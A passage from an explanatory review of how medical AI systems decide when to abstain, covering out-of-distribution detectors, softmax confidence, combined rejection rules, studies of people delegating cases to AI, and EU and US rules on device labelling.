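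The usual solution is to set the threshold using only familiar inputs. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets it so that a large share of those inputs pass. For example, an engineer could score 1,000 familiar scans that the model did not train on, sort them from most to least familiar, and place the threshold just after the 950th. If future familiar scans are similar, the detector will wrongly flag about 5% of them.

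This controls only one of the two possible errors. *TSRE* (2025) treats OOD detection as a statistical test that assumes the input is familiar and rejects that assumption if the score is low enough. As with any such test, failing to reject the assumption is not evidence that it is true. A scan that passes may be familiar, or it may be new in a way that the score does not measure.

Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 scans through a detector with this threshold, and ten of them are unfamiliar. The detector will wrongly flag about 50 of the 990 familiar scans. If its false-pass rate is 29%, as in the near-OOD test of *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging*, it will catch about seven of the ten unfamiliar scans. If the rate is 66.5%, as in Li and colleagues' tests of softmax confidence, it will catch about three. The number of false alarms is the same in both cases, so staff cannot use it to estimate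 how many unfamiliar scans the detector missed.

The hospital can measure the false-pass rate for problems it can anticipate, for example by giving the detector scans of the wrong body part. But detectors already handle those inputs best, and a perfect score on knee scans is little help in estimating how many unseen diseases will pass.

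## Confidence scores and detectors tested on the same errors

A confidence score and an OOD detector both give each input a number, so researchers can test both by checking whether the wrong answers get the least trusted numbers. Until recently, researchers mostly tested confidence scores on familiar inputs and tested detectors on whether they could recognise unfamiliar ones. Several studies since 2022 have tested both on the same errors. Softmax confidence, the simplest score, has usually done about as well as anything else, except when the input belongs to a class the model has no label for.

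### Errors that a perfect detector misses

Guérin and colleagues started with an ideal detector. They paired each of three collections of small labelled images with nine sets of unfamiliar ones. Three of the nine sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images. They ran the resulting 27 tests on two networks. Because they knew which images were unfamiliar, they could simulate a detector that rejected exactly those, then count the errors it let through.

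In most tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share when the images were altered or adversarial. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Every rejection of an image from a new class was justified, because the network had no correct label to give. But the detector also rejected many altered and adversarial images that the network had labelled correctly.

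The 7% depends on the mix of inputs, and a hospital should expect worse. Suppose a network gets 7.5% of familiar images wrong, and a test contains 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from new classes. The network makes 1,075 errors, and the detector catches the 1,000 on new classes, or 93%. If the test contains only 100 images from new classes, the network makes 175 errors and the detector catches 100, or 57%.

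Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing methods, four based on logits and two on features. The methods ranked differently at recognising unfamiliar images than at catching errors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws a box around the features of each class's training images and flags whatever falls outside. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but had no such lead at catching unfamiliar images.

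Training images that a network had misclassified tended to be outliers that stretched the detector's boxes, which define what it counts as normal. One network had misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Building the boxes without such images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

### Softmax confidence against more elaborate scores

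*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, by Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, compares 13 scores on six image collections, including wildlife photographs and tissue slides, using AURC, where lower is better. Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs, was best or nearly best in every kind of test except those with new classes.

The table shows the AURC of two scores, both computed with a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on one collection of everyday photographs.

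| Test images | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Unseen varieties of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes, similar photographs | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes, a different photo collection | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| New classes, house numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The last three rows are not comparable with the first three because, in those later tests, every image from a new class counts as an error and the researchers removed the familiar errors.

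Jaeger and colleagues conclude that detectors outperform confidence scores mainly when the new classes are very different from the old ones, and lose this advantage when the classes are similar. The published figures are more mixed. The Mahalanobis distance also beat softmax on similar new classes in this collection, but did much worse than softmax on wildlife photographs (36.0% against 26.7%).

The choice of measure can change which method ranks higher. ConfidNet is an extra network trained to predict how much probability the classifier gives to the correct label. Its developers reported that it separated right answers from wrong ones better than Monte Carlo dropout did, and Jaeger and colleagues confirmed this. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so it left fewer silent failures overall. If researchers look only at AUROC, which measures how well right and wrong answers are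 separated, a method that makes the classifier less accurate can even score higher, as long as the extra errors are easy to spot.

Rounding has also made softmax worse at finding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so very high confidences round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. With a vision transformer on one set of small photographs, the usual 32-bit precision reduced the AUROC for finding errors from 0.949 to 0.859. Studies that compared a new method with softmax on such networks may therefore have understated softmax's performance. Calculating in 64-bit precision fixes most of the problem.

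*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) also concludes from earlier evaluations that elaborate scores rarely beat simple ones at finding errors.

### The same comparison on medical images

Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, tested nine scores on six kinds of medical image, including chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and photographs of the retina. They did not deliberately add unfamiliar inputs, so they mainly tested how well the scores detected ordinary errors. No method consistently beat softmax confidence. Ensembles made the classifiers more accurate but did not reliably make the remaining errors easier to find. A distance-based method with good earlier results in OOD detection had no consistent advantage either.

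The scores were still useful, with an AUROC above 0.75 on every dataset. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejected 20% of the right answers, it missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, added the kinds of changes a hospital might encounter. The table gives the AURC of plain softmax confidence. A dash means they did not run that test.

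| | Familiar | Corrupted | New site or batch | Unseen variants of disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | – |
| Skin images | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | – |
| Lung nodules on CT | 6.7% | 8.2% | – | 12.1% |

The skin model had to label each lesion benign or malignant. For the last test, the researchers kept two subtypes out of training: a group of benign keratosis-like lesions, and actinic keratosis, which they counted as malignant. AURC rose from 0.5% to 49.3%, close to the roughly 50% that random guesses with random confidence would give. Many of the unseen benign lesions had rough skin and irregular shapes, like the malignant lesions in the training data, and this resemblance seems to have caused the model's most confident errors.

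None of the nine scores in the study solved the problem, and the best still had an AURC of 45.5% on the unseen subtypes. The study did not test a detector that measures distance from the training data, so it doesn't show whether one would have caught these lesions. The skin results for Monte Carlo dropout match those for plain softmax to every published digit, so dropout apparently had no effect there and its results add no independent evidence.

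The alternatives to softmax also behaved inconsistently. Bungert and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout made results worse on darkened chest X-rays and better on brightened ones. Another method performed best on skin images from one clinic but fell behind on images from another. A hospital therefore can't assume that a score that worked at a neighbouring site will work on its own scans.

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, directly tested whether better novelty detection leads to better abstention. Their main model identifies which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. They also trained models to identify the scanner, the type of image and the mother's weight group, and used each model's uncertainty to assess the main model's answers. They trained five models for each combination of the four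 tasks and eight uncertainty measures, 160 in total.

The models trained to identify scanners were the best at recognising images from other sites, including lower-quality images from African clinics. But they were worse at choosing when the main model should abstain. The answers that remained after abstention were generally more accurate when the uncertainty scores came from models trained on the main task. This is probably because a new scanner changes how every image looks but makes only some of them hard to read. Wong and colleagues recommend choosing a method by how well it detects OOD images if the aim is to decide when to retrain a model, and by how well it chooses when to abstain if the aim is to refer individual patients.

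Softmax is harder to use when the model draws an outline around an organ or a tumour, because it gives a separate confidence for every pixel and someone has to combine them. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to find bad outlines in five collections of 3D scans. The most consistent method was to run several networks and measure how much their outlines overlap.

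### Why distance adds little to confidence

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain why a detector that is better at spotting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can be worse at catching the model's errors. Tests of OOD detection reward ranking all familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones, including familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. A detector can therefore improve its result by scoring those misclassified inputs higher, whereas a hospital would want them scored lower.

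The energy score did this in one of their experiments, where the network recognised 200 kinds of object and the unfamiliar images were nature photographs. The energy score beat softmax at OOD detection. But it was no better at separating unfamiliar images from right answers, and it was worse at separating wrong answers on familiar images from right ones, so its whole advantage came from giving higher confidence to those wrong answers.

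Adding a distance to the confidence score may not help either. *ShiftGuard* (2026) describes a classifier with ten labels and an accuracy of about 92%. Feature distance was somewhat useful for finding errors, but less so than confidence, and combining distance, confidence and entropy also worked less well than confidence alone. The classifier's most common mistakes were between cats and dogs. An ordinary photograph of a cat is probably close to the training data even when the model labels it a dog, so a distance score is unlikely to flag it. These results come from a single run on one dataset.

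Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, offer a more general explanation. Training pushes the information that separates the classes into the feature directions that the last layer uses, so a distance across all the features mostly repeats information softmax already uses. In one comparison, they measured how unusual an image was for its predicted class rather than for the whole training set. This raised a feature score's AUROC for finding errors by 5.6 points when they used the score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

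The paper's own method removes the 512 main directions from an image's features and keeps the rest, which has little effect on softmax. It measures how far this remainder lies from the remainders of training images in the predicted class, then combines that distance with softmax confidence. The combination matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 tests with changed images.

That record is more impressive than the size of the gains. Two versions of the same network gained 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC. The gains were larger for networks whose softmax confidence was weak, and larger for natural changes in the photographs than for artificial damage. Shin and Kim tuned every setting on familiar images alone, so a hospital would not have to guess what its unfamiliar scans will look like. But the tests measured errors on classes the networks had learned, so they provide little evidence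 about unseen diseases.

### Errors or novelty as the target

These results matter only if catching errors is the right aim, and researchers disagree about that. Guérin and colleagues regard novelty as a poor stand-in for error, partly because novelty is hard to define. Test datasets come with correct answers, so researchers can count the errors a judge catches. Jaeger and colleagues also argue for testing judges on the classifier's actual errors. Zenk and colleagues point out that when a hospital starts using a model from elsewhere, every scan is technically out-of-distribution, but only some of the model's outlines will be bad.

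Other researchers, including Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, count every accepted unfamiliar input as a failure. Xia and Bouganis give such inputs a separate penalty. The argument for this view is that some right answers are luck. A model with two labels may be right about half the time on a kind of lesion it has never seen. Those right answers are no reason to trust the next one, so an evaluation should not penalize a judge for rejecting them.

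In practice the two sides often agree. Xia and Bouganis define an unfamiliar input as one from a class the model has no label for. The model cannot be right about such an input, so both targets require rejecting it. Lucky guesses don't need a special rule, because nobody knows at the time which guesses are lucky. If the model's true chance of being right is 50% on a group of inputs, Chow's rule already rejects them all whenever one error is worse than two referrals.

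The two targets conflict when the model classifies unfamiliar inputs correctly, such as the tuberculosis scans that the Indian model correctly classified as abnormal. The judge should accept these inputs if its task is only to catch errors, but reject them if its task is to catch anything unfamiliar.

There is a practical case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs at first. A hospital knows on the first day that a scan came from a new machine, but it learns whether the model read the scan correctly only after a person has checked. Until staff have checked enough scans, novelty is a reasonable warning sign. Once they have measured the model's accuracy on scans from the new machine, it is hard to justify rejecting scans merely because the machine is new.

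### A rule that combines both

Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for a system that receives both hard familiar inputs and unfamiliar ones. The rule uses three costs:

- c_in for rejecting a familiar input
- c_out for accepting an unfamiliar input
- 1 − c_in − c_out for accepting a wrong answer on a familiar input

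Let p be the probability that the model's top label is right if the input is familiar. Let in(x) be the density of familiar inputs at x, meaning how readily the familiar source produces an input like x, and let out(x) be the same for the unfamiliar source. The expected cost of accepting x is then

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) × in(x) + c_out × out(x),

and the expected cost of rejecting it is c_in × in(x). Dividing both by in(x) gives the rule. The system should reject x when

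(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × out(x)/in(x) > c_in.

The first term measures doubt about the label, and the second measures how much better the unfamiliar source explains the input. The table shows the calculation for three invented scans. Both costs are set at 0.1, so the system rejects a scan when the total is above 0.1.

| Scan | Top probability | Density ratio | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
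| Clear | 0.97 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.044 | Accept |
| Ambiguous | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.130 | Reject |
| Alien but confident | 0.99 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.508 | Reject |

Used alone, a confidence threshold would accept the third scan before the first, and an out-of-distribution detector would pass the second, which looks the most familiar of the three.

The rule amounts to a confidence threshold that rises as the input looks stranger. With these costs, the threshold is 87.5% when the density ratio is 0, 90% when it is 0.2 and 100% when it is 1. Above a ratio of 1, no level of confidence is high enough.

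Two older rules are special cases of this one. If accepting an unfamiliar input carries no penalty (c_out = 0), the second term disappears, leaving Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, the first term disappears and the decision depends only on the density ratio.

High confidence on unfamiliar inputs is a real problem. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a classifier for surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% on familiar images it labelled "grasper" and 94% on images from another dataset that it gave the same label.

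Softmax can produce this pattern because it divides all the probability among the labels it has. Suppose one scan has a 90% chance of showing an unseen disease, a 9% chance of pneumonia and a 1% chance of fluid. A model with labels only for pneumonia and fluid will report 90% for pneumonia. If the chances for a second scan are 10%, 54% and 36%, the model will report 60% for pneumonia. A threshold of 75% accepts the first answer, which has a 9% chance of being right, and rejects the second, which has a 54% chance. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that softmax confidence can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions about unseen classes.

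Xia and Bouganis had earlier proposed a different combination, called SIRC. It multiplies the model's doubt, 1 − p, by a factor that grows as a second score, based on the features, falls. With their settings, the factor is 1.05 for a typical familiar input, 2 when the second score is three standard deviations below average, and 21 when it is six below. A doubt of 3% becomes 3.2%, 6% or 63%. This leaves the softmax ranking of ordinary inputs almost unchanged, so the method keeps most of softmax's ability to find errors on familiar inputs. Its weakness is that a tiny doubt stays small after multiplication. If the model is 99.9% confident, even a factor of 21 raises the doubt only to about 2%. The optimal rule adds the two terms instead, so high confidence cannot cancel strong evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

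### Why the density ratio is hard to estimate

The optimal rule requires the density of unfamiliar inputs, which here are scans the hospital has not yet received. A good model of familiar scans is not enough, as Li, Lu and colleagues showed with their example of cat and dog breeds, because it gives only one of the two densities in the ratio.

One option is to use an existing out-of-distribution score in place of the ratio. Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with a network trained on ImageNet and eight sets of unfamiliar images. With one feature-based score, the combined rule beat plain softmax on five sets and lost on three. With another, it lost on all eight. Scale may be part of the problem, because the formula needs an actual ratio, and a score that ranks inputs well can still be far too large or too small to add to a probability.

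Another solution is to learn the ratio from unlabelled inputs collected while the system is in use. An engineer trains a network to tell these inputs from the training data, and its output gives an estimate of how much more common each kind of input has become. Because most of the collected inputs are familiar, the engineer then has to correct for their share:

out(x)/in(x) = [mix(x)/in(x) − s] / (1 − s),

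where mix(x) is the density of the collected inputs and s is the share of them that are familiar.

This correction magnifies mistakes. Suppose 10% of the collected scans are unfamiliar. A scan has a density ratio of 5 if it is 1.4 times as common in the collection as in the training data, and a ratio of 1 if it is equally common in both. If only 1% of the collected scans are unfamiliar, a scan with a ratio of 5 is just 1.04 times as common in the collection. The network then has to detect a 4% difference in frequency to recognise a scan that the rule should clearly reject.

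The learned ratio also depends on which outliers the engineer collected for training. Learning the ratio often gave the best results when those outliers came from the same source as the ones in the test, but the simpler method of plugging in an existing score often did better when the sources differed.

The values of c_in and c_out are also difficult to set, because they depend partly on how common unfamiliar inputs are. In their main tests, Narasimhan and colleagues used equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, a mix few hospitals would receive, and treated accepting an unfamiliar image as three times as bad as making an error on a familiar one.

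### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues avoid estimating the ratio. Their system accepts an answer only if an OOD score passes one threshold and softmax confidence passes another. They extend AURC to compare this system with ones that use a single score. For each share of familiar inputs that the system accepts, they find the pair of thresholds with the lowest selective risk, then average those risks.

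The table gives results for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Lower figures are better.

| Judge | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Narasimhan and colleagues' rule, with a feature-based score | 24.4% | 10.2% |
| Softmax and Mahalanobis distance, two thresholds | 22.6% | 7.7% |

Using two thresholds reduced the average risk by about a fifth for far OOD inputs but by only 6% for near ones. The theoretically optimal rule did slightly worse than plain softmax, which again suggests that the problem is the values fed into the rule.

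The comparison favours the two-threshold system, because the measure uses whichever pair of thresholds did best on the test results. The available pairs include a detector threshold so low that every input passes, which is the same as using softmax alone, so the two-threshold system can never do worse than softmax.

In a fairer test, Li, Sha and colleagues also set the thresholds with one kind of unfamiliar image and then tested the system on another kind, handwritten digits. They measured F1, which is high when most accepted answers are right and the system answers most familiar inputs correctly. Softmax alone scored 24.4, the detector alone 24.9 and the two together 26.0. With the best thresholds for the digits, the two together would have scored 31.9. Adding a second score raised F1 by one or two points, and the best thresholds would have raised it by about six more.

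Better training helped more than an extra detector when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones (near OOD). On a smaller set of photographs, an ordinary network with softmax confidence had an average risk of 20.2% for these inputs. The best added score lowered it to 19.6%. Training the network on more heavily altered images, with a more stable training procedure, lowered it to 17.3% with softmax alone. For far OOD inputs, the two approaches did about equally well.

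## People deciding which cases the AI should be given

A person can withhold a case from an AI system, whereas confidence scores and detectors can help assess a case only after the software has received it. A doctor can check a device's *indications for use*, the maker's statement of which patients and conditions it is for, and decide not to use it on a patient who falls outside them. A radiographer can choose which program receives a scan, and someone with a medical question can decide not to ask a chatbot. These people decide before the AI has produced an answer or a confidence score, so they have to predict how well it would do.

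### What the gatekeeper has to know

If time and cost don't matter and no third reader is available, a person should give the AI a case when the AI is more likely than they are to get it right. The person therefore has to know how reliable both they and the AI are on that particular case. If the AI is right on 94% of chest X-rays and the doctor on 90%, a doctor who relied on these averages would send every X-ray to the AI, including one of a small child that its makers never meant it to read. To do better, the doctor has to recognise the features of a case that change the odds, such as the patient's age, the scanner or an implant.

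People have an advantage because the image often lacks relevant information. For example, an X-ray's pixels do not include the patient's date of birth. The radiographer who positioned the patient may know that a bright shape is an implant, or that the file carries the wrong patient's name. A doctor who has just examined the patient might notice at once that a head scan was flipped from left to right, which Graham and colleagues' detector could hardly detect.

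A person can also apply a written rule such as "adults only". The rule needs no training data, threshold or calibration set, and it works however confident the model is. It excludes a 16-year-old whose scan looks like an adult's, whereas a detector that sees only the image would probably accept the scan.

But a rule can cover only limits that someone has already identified and that staff can see in advance. In the invented hospital with 1,000 scans and 86 errors, a rule against using the AI with the new scanner would withhold 50 scans. It would prevent ten errors but also lose 40 right answers, leaving 76 errors among 950 answers, or 8%. A rule like this couldn't pick out the 30 scans with an unseen disease, because nobody knows which patients have it until someone reads the scans.

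The patient's history can help identify some cases the AI should not be given. If a patient has had a bad fall and the AI cannot report fractures, the doctor can send the X-ray straight to a radiologist. The drawback is that the AI also does not get the X-rays of patients who fell but broke nothing.

### Delegating images to an AI

When no rule covers a case, the person deciding whether to give it to the AI has to estimate the odds unaided. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues tested how well people do this, using 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (2022). The details are in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* (2019), a manuscript they later extended.

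Each photograph came with ten possible labels, one of them right. The AI was Inception v3, a long-outdated image network. In the first experiment, 449 people recruited online earned five cents for each right answer. One group classified every image. A second group knew the AI's overall accuracy and could hand it any image, earning the same five cents if the AI was right. In a third arrangement, the AI passed an image to people whenever its top score was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

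| Arrangement | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 72% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87% |

People who could delegate to the AI showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy and remained less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI delegated to people, accuracy was ten points higher than the AI's alone. The largest possible gain was about 13 points, because the person and the AI were both wrong on about a tenth of the images.

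The researchers simulated the third arrangement. Participants classified all 100 images, and the researchers then worked out which images the AI would have delegated to them. This meant that nobody was given a set made up only of images that were hard for the AI. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, describes a study by Hemmer and colleagues in which AI delegation improved people's performance and satisfaction, whether or not they knew that the AI was delegating.

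To find out why people delegated badly, Fügener and colleagues ran a second experiment with 453 people, who rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. One group delegated freely. The researchers advised a second group to delegate every image rated below 4, and the software delegated those images automatically for a third group.

| Group | Images delegated | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 13% | 75% |
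| Advised | 34% | 77% |
| Automatic | 34% | 78% |

People followed the advice, so a dislike of algorithms does not explain the poor results. Even automatic delegation only raised their performance to the level of the AI alone. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked *metaknowledge*, the ability to tell what they know. Average certainty rose with average accuracy on the 59 easier images, but the two were unrelated on the 41 images that fewer than 70% of people got right.

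People still had some idea of when they were likely to be wrong. In the free-choice group, people who kept an image were right 43% of the time when they rated their certainty 1, 52% at 2, 68% at 3 and 87% at 4, so their ratings would make a usable confidence score. The two findings are compatible if people can tell easy images from hard ones but not hard images from very hard ones.

The experiments also show little about whether people can learn an AI's limits, because participants knew only its overall accuracy. In a later experiment with 289 people, half saw the AI's answer and the right answer after every image. This group delegated no more than the other (12.4% against 12.0%) and was no more accurate. That is weak evidence that feedback doesn't help, because accuracy in both groups was only about 54%, some 20 points below the earlier experiments, and at least half of the participants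 delegated no more than one or two images in the whole session.

The AI had to judge its own competence only on familiar kinds of images. It had learned from the same collection of photographs, its average top score of 76.9% almost matched its accuracy, and the right label was always among the ten. When the researchers reduced the resolution of the images, the AI's accuracy fell to 54%, but delegating to people still raised accuracy to about 63% at the best threshold. That result is encouraging for moderate changes in image quality, but it does not cover diseases missing from the labels, where the AI may be confidently wrong and keep the case.

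The researchers advise people to delegate when unsure, because handing over a case you would get wrong cannot make the result worse. That holds when the only choice is between one person and one AI, as in these experiments. In a clinic, a doctor who is unsure can also ask a colleague, and should do so if the AI is likely to be wrong as well.

### Guessing where a chatbot will succeed

People who use a chatbot usually have to estimate its limits from a few earlier answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people doing this. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

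For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates, but the revisions they did make followed a pattern. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict whether an estimate would change, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.81. It predicted revisions more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

A language model's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also kept track of football players swapping positions in one question but failed an almost identical one. In both cases, seeing the first answer had made participants more confident that the model would get the second question right. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found a related error in laboratory experiments. People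 judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it is for a human, so they treat failure on a task that humans find easy as strong evidence that the AI is bad in general, which it may not be.

A more capable model can therefore do worse in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user of the first model soon learns to ask it only about arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. A user of the second may conclude that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks all three kinds of question equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong.

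To measure this effect in eight real models, the researchers compared the models' answers with BERT's estimates of what people would believe. Let b be the believed chance of a right answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each question scores

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b),

and the researchers scaled the average so that a perfect set of beliefs scores 1. The weight α sets how much misplaced trust matters. A user with that weight should ask the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is the formula for the guessing threshold in an exam that penalises errors.

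At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569. At 99%, it scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much weaker Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the largest models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

The reversal is small, however. At a threshold of 99%, α is 99, so nearly the whole score comes from questions that the model got wrong. The scores imply that people would have put the chance of a right answer to those questions at a little over 60% for every model. The best and worst models differ by only about one percentage point, and that difference is based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on estimated beliefs. The more useful result is that, after seeing one answer, people would have been too confident in all eight models on the questions they got wrong.

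Most people who use an AI system see more than one of its answers. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people three tasks with the same simulated assistant. Its answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds. In each round, people either answered themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw the right answer.

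People adjusted their expectations in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose someone expects the assistant to be right 60% of the time and is as sure of this as if they had seen four earlier answers. After one error, the expectation should fall to 48% (2.4 right answers out of five). Someone who adjusts half as far would lower it only to 54%. The researchers inferred how firmly people held each belief from what they said they would think after a right or wrong answer, so part of the finding is that people changed their expectations less than they had predicted.

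Expectations also carried over between tasks. A person who finished one task with an expectation ten points higher started the next with one about three points higher. Some carry-over is reasonable, because the same system performs all three tasks, and a user who has watched it fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. Biswas and colleagues are therefore too strict when they treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated. Whether three points in ten is too much depends on how closely a real system's abilities are correlated. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) offers clearer evidence of a mistake, because its participants expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after they had observed otherwise.

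### A task chosen to lie beyond the model's ability

Professionals might be expected to judge better in their own field. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers gave about half of them a problem designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. The consultants had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the notes changed the right answer. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 went wrong if someone simply pasted in the materials.

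Some consultants worked without AI, some could use GPT-4, and some could use it after receiving videos and documents on how to write good instructions for it.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence and persuasiveness, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Access to GPT-4 lowered the consultants' accuracy, even though they were free to ignore it and most of those without it solved the problem. Graders who did not know the right answer found the reports from consultants with access more convincing. The other half of the consultants worked on a new shoe, a project that suited GPT-4, and those with access finished more of their 18 tasks, faster and with better results.

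Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this uneven boundary a *jagged frontier*, because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. Their experiment supports the idea, but it includes only one task beyond the frontier, chosen because GPT-4 failed at it, so it does not measure how often people misjudge the boundary. No consultant worked on both projects, so the results do not show whether success with GPT-4 on the shoe project would have led someone to trust it on the brand project. The design also cannot separate a poor decision to use the AI from a poor decision to accept its answer.

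The journal version appeared in March 2026, but the study's GPT-4 model dates from April 2023. Newer models may well solve the brand problem, and the researchers note that any task can move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. A gatekeeper could then give the AI more cases, but what staff learned about the old model's failures may no longer apply.

The training seems to have made matters worse, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups was significant only at the 10% level. Hospitals that hope to solve the problem with a general course on AI therefore have reason for caution. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy began with higher expectations of the assistant, whatever the task. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* cites a study by Pinski and colleagues in which AI-literate users delegated more consistently with their own assessments.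 That helps only if the assessments are good, and a doctor needs to know about the particular device to make good ones.

### Written limits and the law

The gatekeeper can get some of this knowledge from a device's written scope of use. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets relevant duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider, usually the maker, to supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets a person understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias and decide not to use it in a particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people and, where it controls the input data, make sure the data suit the intended purpose.

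None of these duties applies yet, because amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and education, have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. The duties were postponed so that standards and support measures could be put in place first, according to the European Parliament's summary. The EU's medical device rules already require manufacturers to state what a device is for.

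American law puts the duty mainly on the manufacturer. Labelling for a prescription device must give doctors the information they need to use it safely for its intended purpose, including its indications and any relevant contraindications. But the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate the practice of medicine, and doctors may generally use a legally marketed device outside its indications. The EU Act, by contrast, will require hospitals to follow the instructions.

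The FDA has also proposed more specific advice for AI in a January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft includes an example of a *model card*, a short summary of what a model does, how its developers tested it and where it may fail. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that the agency encourages clear labelling of a device's functions and limitations. The draft is not binding, and an FDA agenda lists the final version as forthcoming.

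A label can also go out of date while the device is in use. American manufacturers can agree a *predetermined change control plan* with the FDA, which lets them make certain planned changes without a new submission. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, such a plan includes labelling or notification requirements for the changes. If those notices don't reach the radiographer who chooses the program, the hospital will keep applying the old limits.

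Even an up-to-date label describes broad groups of patients, so, like a perfect OOD detector, it can include cases outside the system's competence and exclude cases the system could handle safely. A label that covers adult chest X-rays includes those showing a pneumothorax without a drain, or a fracture that the model has no category for. It excludes a 17-year-old whose chest looks like an adult's.

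Staff also have to remember the rule. If someone sends a child's scan to a program for adults, the answer may look normal, so nobody has a reason to report a mistake. A hospital can estimate how often this happens by comparing the program's log with records of patients' ages, scan types and scanners. Software could also check those fields and block unsuitable cases, but it would depend on the records being right, so it would miss a mislabelled scan that a radiographer might have caught.

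## People deciding whether to accept the AI's answer

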